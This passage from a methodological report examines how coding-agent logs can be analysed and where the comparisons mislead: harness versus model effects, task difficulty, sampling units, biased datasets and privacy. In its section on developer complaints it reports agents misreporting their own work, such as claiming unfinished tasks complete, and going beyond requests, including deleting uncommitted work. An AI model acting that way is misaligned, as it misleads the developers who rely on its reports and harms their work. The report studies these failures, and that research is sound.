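where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of solved and unsolved runs. If every solved run is paired with every unsolved one, U/(n₁n₂) is the share of pairs in which the solved run has the higher value. A positive r therefore means that solved runs tend to have lower values. The average r for length was 0.32, so the unsolved run was the longer one in about 66 of every 100 pairs.

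For each signal, the next table counts the combinations in which it was associated with solved runs and those in which it was associated with unsolved runs. The table covers the 119 combinations that had enough runs of both kinds, and leaves out cases where the signal had no measurable effect.

| Signal | Lower value went with success | Higher value went with success | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|
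| Length of the run | 111 | 4 | 0.320 |
| Return to an earlier pattern of actions | 113 | 3 | 0.263 |
| Commands repeated word for word | 86 | 15 | 0.066 |
| Share of exploration | 61 | 44 | 0.018 |
| Share of edits | 60 | 42 | 0.026 |
| Share of tests | 29 | 55 | −0.036 |
| Share of turns with an error | 47 | 48 | 0.006 |

Neither a long search phase nor frequent testing therefore has a fixed meaning. Even running a test after an edit, which many developers would call good practice, was associated with success in 50 combinations and with failure in 33. Recovering quickly from the first series of errors was associated with success in 44 and with failure in 54.

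Ma and colleagues suggest that the harness changes what an error means. Many errors may mean that the agent is persistently repairing its work if the harness is built around short cycles of editing and testing, or that it is stuck if the harness encourages long exploration. This is plausible, but in the study's only test of an intervention, on 14 tasks, the number solved rose from two to three.

The counts also overstate the disagreement between agents. If errors were unrelated to success in every agent, chance alone would still make about half the effects positive and half negative, yet Ma and colleagues treat an even split as direct evidence that a signal has opposite meanings in different agents.

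Better evidence comes from I², the share of the variation between combinations that exceeds what sampling noise would produce. For the error rate it was 69 percent, so some of the disagreement is real, but the effects are probably small. With about 500 runs per combination, half of them solved, noise alone would give r a standard deviation of about 0.05. An I² of 69 percent implies real differences of roughly 0.08. At r = 0.08, the solved run has the lower error rate in 54 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. For most agents, the error rate seems to be a weak signal in either direction.

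### What the harness changes and what the model changes

Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each appeared in six to eight harnesses in the collection. With the model held fixed, the harness accounted for 17 to 90 percent of the variation in features such as the share of exploration. Two products that run the same model can therefore produce very different logs.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the harness explains why the effects differ between combinations. For length, the harness explained 64 percent of the differences and the model family 10 percent. This comparison favours the harness, because there were 43 harnesses and only six model families, and more labels fit more of the variation by chance. Randomly shuffled harness labels explained 33 percent on average. The 64 percent for length is well above that, but the harness's figures for the error rate and the shares of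 exploration, edits and tests are not. For the share of tests and for testing after an edit, only the model family explained more than chance would. Most harnesses also appeared with just one model family, so the two influences are hard to separate.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the model matters more than the harness. It covers 9,374 logs from 19 agents, which combine 8 harnesses with 14 models. Nearly every agent attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Within SWE-agent, changing the model moved the success rate by up to 51.5 percentage points. Changing the harness made less difference, and the gap between harnesses shrank with newer models, from 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5.

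The study also counted how often two agents had the same result on a task. Agents with the same model agreed on 71 to 93 percent of tasks, and agents with the same harness on 47 to 88 percent. Differences in success rates explain part of this gap. In SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus solved 15.1 percent of tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6 percent, so their results could match on at most 48.5 percent. But the two agents with Claude Opus 4.5 tended to solve the same tasks. They agreed on 93 percent, compared with the roughly 67 percent their success rates would produce if their results were independent.

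The findings conflict less than they seem to, because *Beyond Resolution Rates* mainly explains which tasks an agent solves, while Ma and colleagues explain what its log looks like and how that relates to success. Ma and colleagues also included harnesses with a fixed sequence of stages, where the design largely determines the length of the log. A planning pattern may therefore reveal a lot about the harness even when the model determines whether the work succeeds.

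### How difficulty makes long logs look harmful

Several studies have found that failed runs are longer than successful ones. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, found that failed runs were on average 12.6 to 82.5 percent longer for SWE-agent, OpenHands and Prometheus, and suggested that stopping some runs early could save computation. *Beyond Resolution Rates* found that failed runs were longer for all 19 agents it studied, by 14.0 to 111.9 percent.

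Neither comparison accounts for difficulty. A hard task needs more searching and testing, so a run on it tends to be long whether or not it succeeds. Agents also fail more often on hard tasks. The failed runs therefore include more hard tasks and are longer on average, even if the extra steps did no harm. The following invented figures for one agent show how strong this effect can be:

| Tasks | Solved runs | Average steps | Failed runs | Average steps |
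|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 22 | 10 | 20 |
| Hard | 30 | 55 | 70 | 50 |
| All | 120 | 30.3 | 80 | 46.3 |

Failed runs are 9 percent shorter than solved ones on both the easy and the hard tasks, but 53 percent longer over all tasks combined.

To remove the effect of difficulty, *Beyond Resolution Rates* compared runs on the same task. For each task t, it calculated

Δ(t) = average length of failed runs − average length of solved runs.

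This was possible for the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. On these tasks, the apparent harm from long runs reversed. Solved runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and the solved runs were longer on 263 of the tasks (63 percent).

The reversal does not show that working longer helps. On any one task, the solved and failed runs came from different agents, and the stronger agents may simply take more steps. The first comparison controls for the agent but not the task, and the second for the task but not the agent. A model that includes both would be

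Lₐₜ = αₐ + τₜ + βFₐₜ + εₐₜ,

where Lₐₜ is the length of agent a's run on task t, αₐ the agent's usual length, τₜ the adjustment for the task, and εₐₜ the remaining variation. Fₐₜ is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded, so β is the extra length that goes with failure. Even this would miss cases where a task is unusually hard for one particular agent. Several runs of the same agent on the same task would be better, but the study had only one of each.

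Task difficulty also weakens the most consistent result in Ma and colleagues' study. Shorter runs were associated with success in 111 of 119 combinations, but all the agents worked on tasks from the same benchmark. If the same tasks are hard for most of them, nearly all will show this association. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out difficulty as an explanation. Agreement across many agents therefore doesn't show that long runs cause failure, or that stopping them early would do no damage.

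The length of a run also doesn't show what the agent did with its steps. On a Django task that needed a one-line fix, SWE-agent took 37 actions with Claude 4 Sonnet and 36 with GPT-4. With Claude 4 Sonnet it reproduced the bug, made a single edit and checked it several times, whereas with GPT-4 it produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

### Late edits

The timing of the first edit looks like a better signal. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, agents that waited longer before editing solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents. Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (a correlation of −0.78). The study suggests that a monitor could use these opening steps to flag runs unlikely to succeed.

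But these correlations compare different agents, not runs of the same agent. Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent started editing immediately, whatever the size of the required change, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands waited until about step 9.5. If newer models wait longer and solve more tasks, the correlation will appear even if waiting has no effect in any single run. A monitor based on this correlation would flag nearly every run of some agents and hardly any of others.

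Ma and colleagues came closer to testing this within each agent by checking whether it explored the code at all before its first edit. They could test only 40 combinations, largely because most of the others nearly always did the same thing. Exploring first was associated with success in 26 and with failure in 12. This gives some support to the advice to look before editing, but much less than the correlation of 0.68 suggests.

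The share of steps spent on validation has a similar problem. It correlated with success at 0.50 across the 19 agents, yet the Trae harness with the Doubao model solved 78 percent of tasks while spending only 0.1 percent of its steps on validation.

### Adding a plan to the same harness

Experiments avoid much of this confusion because researchers can change one part of an agent and leave the rest alone. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* compared runs with and without a planning component. With the component, the model had to keep the to-do list described earlier, and the harness showed it the current version at each turn. The experiment ran Mistral Medium 3.5 and three sizes of Nemotron-3 on the same tasks. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified, with the figure without planning first.

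| Model | Median turns | Runs that ended without an edit | Issues solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 5 → 40 | 68.6% → 27.8% | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | about the same | 15.6% → 24.4% | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 108 → 74 | 1.4% → 2.4% | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68 → 53 | 2.0% → 1.2% | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 |

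The weakest model often stopped while looking for the bug. Planning kept it working long enough to attempt a repair, so its longer runs were an improvement. The two strongest models already finished their repairs without a plan. For them, planning mostly removed repeated checks after the edit, which lowered the cost with little change in success rate. Only the weakest model's change in success rate was statistically significant.

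An analyst would conclude that longer runs are a sign of better planning after seeing only the first model, but would conclude the opposite after seeing only the last two. The middle-sized model fits neither conclusion, because planning raised its cost and more of its runs ended without an edit.

The pattern was less consistent on Terminal-Bench. Planning lengthened the average run by 67 percent for the smallest model and 7 percent for the largest, but shortened it by 15 percent for the middle-sized one and 23 percent for Mistral. None of the changes in success was significant, and the study ran only 89 tasks, once each per setting. It also tested only one way of planning, so other kinds of plan may have different effects.

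A second change to the harness shows that a count of repeated edits is hard to interpret by itself. The researchers removed the tools for reading, searching and editing files, so the models had to do this work through shell commands. On SWE-bench Verified, the largest Nemotron model's edits to files it had already edited fell from 4.6 to 1.5 per task, and its success rate rose from 65.8 to 69.4 percent. Mistral's repeated edits also fell, from 3.0 to 1.3, but its success rate dropped from 68.6 to 45.4 percent. Nemotron probably combined more work in each command. About a third of Mistral's runs ended before it had edited anything.

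### Which behaviours persist across tasks

If a pattern depends so much on its setting, a model may not have planning habits of its own. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* looked for such habits in 345,667 logs from 21 benchmarks. It excluded logs that contained only results, had too few steps, came from unsuitable models or failed other criteria. It then took at most 30 logs from each combination of model, task type and harness. This left 27,803 logs (8 percent) from 80 models and 50 harnesses. The logs come from benchmarks rather than deployed agents, although the paper calls them "real-world".

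The researchers calculated 318 features, 211 from labelled actions and 107 from the agent's choice of words. After adjusting for the average effects of task type and harness, they applied three tests:

- **Stability:** two random halves of a model's logs on one type of task had to give similar results. This left 179 features.
- **Consistency:** the differences between models on one type of task had to resemble those on other types. This left 118.
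- **Distinctiveness:** differences between models had to account for at least 10 percent of the remaining variation. This left 79, of which 31 concerned actions.

The share of planning among an agent's labelled behaviours passed all three. Its average correlation between task types was 0.52, and differences between models accounted for 24 percent of the variation. A model that often states plans in one kind of work tends to do so in others, but most of the variation is between runs of the same model. The shares of reasoning and reflection also passed. The share of evaluation did not, so how much an agent checks its work may depend more on the situation than on the model.

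The researchers then combined the surviving action features into two broader traits. They call one "planful": the model states its next move at almost every step and returns to planning after it evaluates a result. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on this trait, and GPT-5.1, o3 and o4-mini scored lowest.

These scores do not reliably rank models by planning ability. In one example, GPT-5.1 planned once at the start and then ran long batches of commands, which may be good planning. The score also depends on how much text the log contains, so a model whose reasoning is hidden could appear to plan less than it does. In addition, the planning labels agreed poorly with a human annotator's, and the three tests cannot detect this problem. If the judge regularly mistakes one model's writing style for planning, it will do so in every kind of task, and the mistake will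 look like a stable trait of the model.

Models that stated more plans succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.38. They were also newer, and newer models are usually better for many other reasons. The correlation therefore doesn't show that stating more plans would help an existing model.

### When the success label is wrong

All these comparisons rely on the benchmark's tests to label whether a run succeeded. The tests may reject a correct repair or accept a faulty one. OpenAI reportedly estimated in a July 2026 audit that about 30 percent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. That figure does not apply to SWE-bench Verified, which most of the runs in this section used, but any benchmark of this kind can have the same problem.

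If the errors are unrelated to how the agent worked, they make real differences look smaller. Suppose that a pattern occurs in 60 percent of correct repairs and 40 percent of incorrect ones, and that a fifth of the runs labelled as failures were actually correct. The pattern will then occur in

0.80 × 40 + 0.20 × 60 = 44 percent

of the labelled failures, and the apparent difference falls from 20 to 16 points.

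Errors that depend on the agent's behaviour are more harmful, because they can create or reverse a difference. If a test accepts only the fix the project's developers chose, an agent that remembers this fix from its training may pass after a short run. Another agent may investigate carefully, find a different valid fix and fail, which would make careful investigation look like a cause of failure.

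Comparing runs on the same task gives some protection against faulty tests, because it leaves out tasks that no agent solved, including those whose tests no reasonable repair could pass. It still includes tasks whose tests accept some correct repairs and reject others.

Unsolved tasks are also hard to interpret. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, 55 of the 500 tasks were solved by none of the 19 agents. Twelve of these needed only a small change to one file, and human annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour. The study examined the best agents' attempts and attributed 10 of the failures to poor judgement about where or how to fix the bug, often because the agent treated a symptom and left the cause. Such failures are real if the symptom can return in another form. But an overly narrow test would also make every agent fail, so someone has to check whether each rejected patch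 meets the requirements in the issue.

### Comparisons that remain fair

The fairest way to connect a pattern with success is to run the same agent on the same task many times and compare the successful and failed runs, because the model, harness and task are then identical. Even so, the pattern may result from failure rather than cause it. Researchers can address this by comparing only the steps before the runs diverge, or by changing the behaviour directly, as in the planning experiment.

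A comparison between two models needs the same tasks, tools, instructions, limits and harness version. Ma and colleagues had runs from 33 models in mini-swe-agent, but the harness changed between runs, which may explain some of the differences between the models. They therefore used nine models that had run on version 1.0.0 as their main baseline.

Two harnesses can be compared fairly if both run exactly the same model on the same tasks. The result reflects the combined effect of each harness's instructions, tools and limits, and does not show which of these made the difference. Raw step counts may still be misleading. Agentless, for instance, works through a fixed series of stages, and Ma and colleagues counted each stage as one turn, so they avoided comparing its length directly with that of agents that work in a loop.

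In deployed systems, users decide which agent gets which task, so differences between agents, such as the loop rates at Meta, are weak evidence about the models. Randomly assigning requests to two versions of an agent would make the groups comparable. If that is impossible, an analyst can compare an agent with its own earlier logs from the same kind of work, provided that the model and harness have not both changed since then. Before using a pattern as a warning sign, the analyst should also check that it is associated with failure in that agent's own logs.

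## Which logs are sampled and how this changes the results

Researchers can rarely label every log, even from a single agent, so they sample tool calls, turns, sessions or users. What they sample can change the result severalfold, even if every label is correct.

### Tool calls, turns, sessions and users

Suppose that a product has 100 sessions. Ninety are short, with 10 tool calls each, and ten are long, with 200 calls each. The agent loops in 2 percent of the short sessions and 20 percent of the long ones. (All these figures are invented.) An analyst who samples sessions at random will, on average, find loops in

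0.90 × 2 + 0.10 × 20 = 3.8 percent

of them. Another analyst samples tool calls at random and labels the session that each call came from. The short sessions contain 900 calls and the long ones 2,000, so this analyst will find loops in

(900 × 2 + 2,000 × 20) / 2,900 ≈ 14.4 percent

of the labelled sessions. The second method is more likely to pick a session the more calls it contains, which statisticians call length bias. The average session has 29 calls, but the average sampled call comes from a session with 141.

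Counting by turn or by user gives different results again. Suppose each short session has one turn, each long session has ten, and a loop affects only one turn. One user ran all the long sessions, and 45 others ran two short sessions each.

| Unit | What the analyst calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Share of calls that belong to a session with a loop | 14.4% |
| Session | Share of sessions with a loop | 3.8% |
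| User | Average of the users' individual loop rates | 2.4% |
| Turn | Share of turns with a loop | 2.0% |

All four results are correct, but they measure different things. The share of calls estimates how much of the agent's activity takes place in troubled sessions, and the average over users describes a typical person's experience. Reporting 14.4 percent as the share of sessions would be a mistake.

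If the analyst knows how long each session was, the bias is easy to remove. Each sampled call gets a weight of one divided by the number of calls in its session:

session rate = Σ(yᵢ/Lᵢ) / Σ(1/Lᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 if the session of call i contains a loop and 0 otherwise, and Lᵢ is the session's length in calls. In the example, this brings the 14.4 percent back to 3.8.

### Single calls from Anthropic's API

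Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows the same problem in real data. Part of the study used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which API requests belong to the same session, so it analysed each call separately.

Claude classified each call using only the instructions and conversation that came before it. Such a sample can show that an agent has just encountered an error, but not what it did next. Without session lengths, the correction above is also impossible.

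Anthropic acknowledges that this sample overrepresents deployments that make many calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50 percent of the calls. If, hypothetically, each software task took five times as many calls as any other task, half of the calls would come from only a sixth of the tasks.

The bias can also make an event look rare. Claude classified only 0.8 percent of the calls as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. But if an agent looks up 99 records and then sends one email, its session includes an irreversible action even though only 1 percent of its calls were irreversible.

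For Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and so measure how long the agent worked and why it stopped. But these sessions come from one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software. Claude also sorted 500,000 user interruptions by cause. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 5 percent the user changed the requirements. In another 14 percent, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step personally, so an unfinished plan in one of those logs doesn't indicate that the agent lost track of it.

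### Logs that developers chose to share

SWE-chat contains whole sessions from several products, but only from developers who installed a logging tool called Entire and worked in public repositories (stores of project code). The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories. In its Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2 percent of prompts, the sum of the two rates in the first section.

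Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code more often than it stopped to ask for clarification, which it did in only about 3 percent of turns. Anthropic found the reverse. The results may differ because the studies cover different users and months, or because they counted different things. Anthropic's list of reasons why Claude stopped includes gathering test results, so it covers more than asking questions.

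The main gap in SWE-chat is that a session enters the dataset only through a commit, the step in which a developer saves changes to the project. If the developer throws away everything the agent did, the log may never appear. Baumann and colleagues estimated how much this could matter. The recorded sessions have a mean success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If a share a of all sessions is missing and each of those would have scored zero, the true mean is

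(1 − a) × 73.2,

which gives 65.9 if 10 percent are missing, 58.6 if 20 percent are, and 51.2 if 30 percent are. Nobody knows the real share. A score of zero is also rather harsh, since a developer can learn something useful from an attempt and still discard the code. But loops and abandoned subgoals are probably more common in the missing sessions than in the recorded ones, so rates from SWE-chat are more likely to be too low than too high.

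SWE-chat reports that in 14.7 percent of the turns that users interrupted, the agent's last tool call was the one that ends its planning mode, although these calls make up only about 0.1 percent of all tool calls. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often redirect the agent after it has finished its plan but before it has changed any code. An analyst who studies only turns that ran to completion would miss many of these rejected plans.

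### Logs that include the failures

In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) avoided this gap by collecting logs that are already public. GitHub, the largest host of software projects, lets developers assign work to an agent that runs on GitHub's servers. Anyone can read the logs for public repositories, including those of runs that ended in an error or whose changes the project never accepted. The researchers searched public repositories with at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks) and found agent work in 40,565 of them, or 2.18 percent.

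AgentLogs contains 635,886 "sessions", but Richards and colleagues use the word for one execution of the agent after one request, which is closer to a turn. They call all the executions on one assignment a "task", which is closer to what this report calls a session. There are 363,624 tasks, with an average of 1.7 executions each. Comparing the share of looping "sessions" in AgentLogs with the share in SWE-chat therefore means comparing turns with sessions. In the invented example, that difference alone gave shares of 2.0 and 3.8 percent.

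Executions in AgentLogs with non-empty logs average 45.6 tool calls, compared with about 9 per user prompt in SWE-chat. Some of the extra calls are for setup, because each execution on GitHub starts in a fresh environment. But setup and progress reports make up only 14.2 percent of calls, and the average would still be about 39 without them. This makes AgentLogs a promising source for studying planning, because most turns in other deployed logs are too short to need a plan.

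This dataset has its own biases, however. GitHub's Copilot agent carried out 98.8 percent of the runs for which the dataset identifies the agent, so although the dataset is large, it describes essentially one harness. The model's name is missing for 25.3 percent of the runs. The record of a run also often lacks the project's instruction file or the comment thread that started the work. Both sometimes appear within the log, but they are hard to extract reliably, so an analyst may not know what plan the agent was told to follow.

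The sampling period also affects the results. Between 24 November and 8 December 2025, 35,080 of the 54,299 executions were requests to review code, which are rare in the rest of the dataset. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub recorded reviews this way only briefly. In a sample from those two weeks, most agents would appear to skip editing and testing because nobody had asked them to repair anything.

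### Samples that start from complaints

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and 5,785 came from an early version of SWE-chat. Its data therefore partly overlap with those of Baumann and colleagues, so its results don't independently confirm theirs.

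The researchers looked for breakdowns between the developer and the agent, and counted one only if the developer objected to something in the conversation. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass rejected nearly half of them, often because the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. This left 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93 percent to be genuine. An episode could have more than one label:

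| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Violated an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Issued a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% |

Several of these are failures to follow a plan or report on it honestly. Some agents ignored a request to reuse an existing to-do list, or marked items as done without the approval the developer had asked for. In one session, a developer asked the agent to check whether every part of a task was finished. The agent replied that all ten items were in place, but the developer's next message reported an error caused by a missing database column.

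Most episodes (90.5 percent) only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. Another 8.4 percent caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as the deletion of uncommitted work.

These percentages describe what developers complain about, and many failures never lead to a complaint. Malformed commands and tool calls appear in only 2.9 percent of the episodes, while a classifier flagged tool-call failures in 14 percent of the production logs that Meta sampled at random. The definitions and units differ, but part of the gap probably arises because developers have little reason to complain about an error that the agent has already fixed.

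The selection also limits what the study can show about recovery. The conversation showed how an episode was resolved in only 9.3 percent of cases. In 91.5 percent of those, the agent corrected the problem after the developer pushed back, and in only 3.0 percent did it correct itself. But mistakes that an agent fixes before the developer notices never enter the sample, so the 3.0 percent is compatible with agents that correct themselves very often. In 71 percent of the successful benchmark runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the agent had recovered from at least one error.

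Tang and colleagues point out that the logs miss some kinds of error more than others. Developers usually have to tell the agent when it has broken a rule, but they may fix a small coding error in their editor without telling the agent. Faulty code may therefore be more common relative to broken instructions than the table shows.

Complaints are still a good way to discover which problems exist, provided researchers then use a random sample to measure how common each one is, as Nanda and colleagues did at Meta.

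### Sessions that resemble each other

Sessions from the same person or project tend to have the same problems, so a thousand sessions from ten projects contain less information than a thousand that each come from a different project. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with a breakdown, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.6 percent after a session without one. Malformed commands were especially persistent, perhaps because the agent keeps using the wrong syntax for a developer's system until somebody corrects its instructions.

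The difference between the two figures, 0.183, is approximately the correlation ρ between neighbouring sessions. If all sessions in a repository were equally similar and every repository had m sessions, a sample of n sessions would be worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The average repository in the study has 12.6 sessions, so the formula reduces 20,574 sessions to about 6,600 and makes confidence intervals about 1.8 times as wide. This is only a rough guide. Sessions that are further apart are probably less alike, so the calculation may be too pessimistic, but a few very active repositories would make the real loss larger.

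About 16 percent of SWE-chat's sessions come from a single repository, the code of Entire, the tool that logged them, and Entire's developers are not typical users. If a pattern were 20 percentage points more common there than elsewhere, that repository would raise the overall rate by 3.2 points. Anthropic's study of expertise is less prone to this problem because it covers only about 1.7 sessions per person.

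An analyst can limit the number of sessions from any one user or repository, or report results with and without the largest contributors. Resampling whole repositories gives a better estimate of uncertainty than resampling single sessions. If the same users work in several repositories, resampling by user may be better.

### When the users and models change

A rate can change from one month to the next because different people are using the product. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9 percent. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Suppose that newcomers' share of turns rose from half to three quarters in that time. The overall interruption rate would fall from 7 to 6 percent, even if neither user satisfaction nor the agent's planning had improved.

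Changes in who uses an agent, and for what work, may have affected the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then declined somewhat. Anthropic suspects that new users contributed to the decline, along with people returning from holiday to more narrowly defined work. The median turn stayed at roughly 45 seconds throughout, so tracking only the median would have missed both the rise and the decline.

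The mix of products can also change between versions of a dataset. From the first release of SWE-chat in April 2026 to the September version, Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85 to 68.8 percent, and the share of agent-written code that developers kept rose from 44.3 to 59.4 percent. The rise in kept code could mean that agents improved, but the new sessions also came from other products and from 500 additional repositories.

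Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, with the fitted trend falling by about 0.12 breakdowns per user message. Part of this drop may come from a shift from editor-based agents such as Cursor, which averaged 0.132 breakdowns per message, to command-line agents such as Claude Code, which averaged 0.051. But even a complete switch would account for a drop of only about 0.08, so something else probably improved too, perhaps the models, the harnesses or the users' skill. The SpecStory logs don't record which model ran, so Tang and colleagues can't separate these possible causes.

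Two kinds of breakdown, violated instructions and misreported work, grew as a share of the total, but either could still have become less common. If breakdowns fell from 100 to 60 per thousand messages while the share of violated instructions rose from 35 to 45 percent (again invented numbers), violations would have fallen from 35 to 27 per thousand. The evidence is stronger for violated instructions, whose share rose significantly among both editor-based and command-line agents. The rise in misreported work was not significant in either group separately, so it may be partly due to the growing number of command-line sessions, where misreports make up a larger share of breakdowns.

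To find out whether a new model plans differently, an analyst should compare the old and new versions in the same weeks, for the same users and on similar work. AgentLogs makes part of this comparison possible, because it names the model for about three quarters of the executions. The most common models are Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 25.9 percent of all executions, and Sonnet 4.5, with 17.4 percent.

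### How many logs to read

Reading a few dozen logs is usually enough to find the common problems but not the rare ones. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using 3,211 failed logs in which several models debated a benchmark question over two or more rounds. Their codebook has 6 broad, 11 narrower and 26 fine categories. They repeatedly drew random samples of different sizes and counted how many categories appeared at least once.

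A sample of 50 logs contained all the broad and narrower categories. The fine ones took much longer:

| Logs in the sample | Fine categories found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% |

The last row is true by definition, because the researchers built the codebook from the same 3,211 logs. The table shows how quickly sampling recovers known categories, but it doesn't cover problems that never occurred in these debates. Deployed coding agents do more varied work, so analysing their logs may well require larger samples.

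One of the rarest fine categories, misreading the output of a tool, occurred in 14 of the 3,211 logs. A random sample of 50 has only about a 20 percent chance of including any of them. More generally, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case of a problem that occurs in a share p of logs, an analyst needs about

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

logs. For this category, that is nearly 700.

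Finding a category once takes far fewer logs than measuring how common it is. If 5 of 50 logs contain a loop, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 4 to 21 percent. A sample of 50 logs can therefore be far too small for comparing two agents, even when it is more than enough for writing a codebook.

### Oversampling rare events

Rare events should be sampled separately. A random sample of 10,000 tool calls from SWE-chat would include only about 15 that end the planning mode. An analyst studying what happens after a plan should therefore search for those calls, sample from them, and weight the results, as in the validation procedure described earlier.

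Suppose, again with invented figures, that a product has 10,000 turns, 100 of them very long. The agent replans in 30 percent of the long turns and 1 percent of the others, so the true overall rate is 1.29 percent. A simple random sample of 300 turns would contain about three long ones, perhaps one of which would include replanning. If the analyst instead reads all 100 long turns and 200 of the others, they can expect 30 cases of replanning in the first group and 2 in the second.

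The raw rate in this sample is 32/300, or 10.7 percent, which is far too high. Each long turn counts once, and each of the others stands for 9,900/200 = 49.5 turns, so the corrected rate is

(30 × 1 + 2 × 49.5) / 10,000 = 1.29 percent.

The analyst now has 30 examples of replanning in long turns to study. But the estimate of the overall rate is slightly less precise, with a standard error of about 0.70 percentage points compared with 0.65 for the simple random sample, because the analyst read fewer ordinary turns, where most replanning happens. Oversampling long turns therefore helps an analyst study how agents replan during them, but not estimate how often agents replan overall.

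The analyst must group the logs by something known before labelling, such as turn length, an error flag or an interruption. When weighting the sample, the analyst must also assume that the sampled logs resemble the unread ones in the same group. Pitre and colleagues relied on this assumption when some of their failed debates had no labels. In the setting with the lowest coverage, only 51 percent of failed debates were labelled, so each labelled one counted for about two.

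Weighting cannot correct for logs that had no chance of being selected, such as the discarded sessions missing from SWE-chat or the errors that developers fixed without complaint. In these cases, an analyst can only calculate a range of results under different assumptions, as Baumann and colleagues did for the success ratings.

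## What privacy protection leaves measurable

Even a well-chosen sample is of little use for studying planning if the analyst can't see the parts of the log that matter. These are mostly the requests, the commands and their results, which developers and companies also have the most reason to keep private.

### What a log can expose

When an agent opens a file, its text goes into the log. After an hour of work, the log may contain much of a private program, and also a password or an access key if the agent opened a settings file. File paths often include the user's name or the name of an unannounced product. A test that runs on real data can print customers' addresses.

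In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used a model to check 5,000 conversations with Anthropic's chat assistant and found that about 10 percent contained information that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. Agent logs probably contain more such information, because the agent copies in whole files that the user never chose to share.

A log also shows how somebody works, even without any text. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues sorted GitHub Copilot users into five types using only their tool calls and token counts. One type, 41.7 percent of users, mostly had the agent read and search code. Another, 9.2 percent, gave it long tasks to work through by itself and was relatively more active at weekends. Such facts are harmless as averages over millions of people, but an employer could use them to judge a named developer.

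Researchers outside the company that runs an agent have four kinds of access to its logs:

- They can read full public logs, such as those in AgentLogs.
- They can use logs from which somebody has removed the content, leaving the tool names, times and sizes.
- They can read totals that the company has published.
- They can write questions that a model inside the company answers for each log, and receive only the combined answers.

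| Access | Phase coding | Exact repeats | Replanning | Abandoned subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full public logs | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the log shows the reason for a change | Yes, if the plan and the final code are available |
| Content removed | Partly, from tool names | Only a guess, unless the logs include fingerprints | No, only changes of tool | No |
| Published totals | Only if the company coded the phases | Only if the company counted them | Only if the company counted it | Only if the company counted them |
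| Questions answered inside the company | Yes, but outsiders can't check the labels | Probably, with a program | As a model's judgement | As a model's judgement |

### Logs with the content removed

TraceLab, the collection of 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions, is an example of logs without content. Before releasing it, Zhu and colleagues deleted the users' messages, the agents' output and each tool's input and output text. They kept the tool calls, timestamps, token counts and the number of characters in the deleted messages and tool text. They also replaced user, project and session identifiers with stable pseudonyms. Claude Code and Codex had already encrypted the reasoning.

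Privacy protection preserves the order of events, which is enough to answer some questions. Zhu and colleagues detected compaction from token counts. They looked for steps where the model's input shrank by at least 64,000 tokens. They counted such a drop as compaction if the input had been at least 75 percent of the session's maximum beforehand and stayed below 75 percent of its previous size for the next three steps. Of 1,630 such drops, 1,519 met these conditions, and 86.5 percent of those happened while the agent was in the middle of a request. An analyst can therefore find, without reading any of the text, where an agent may have lost its plan.

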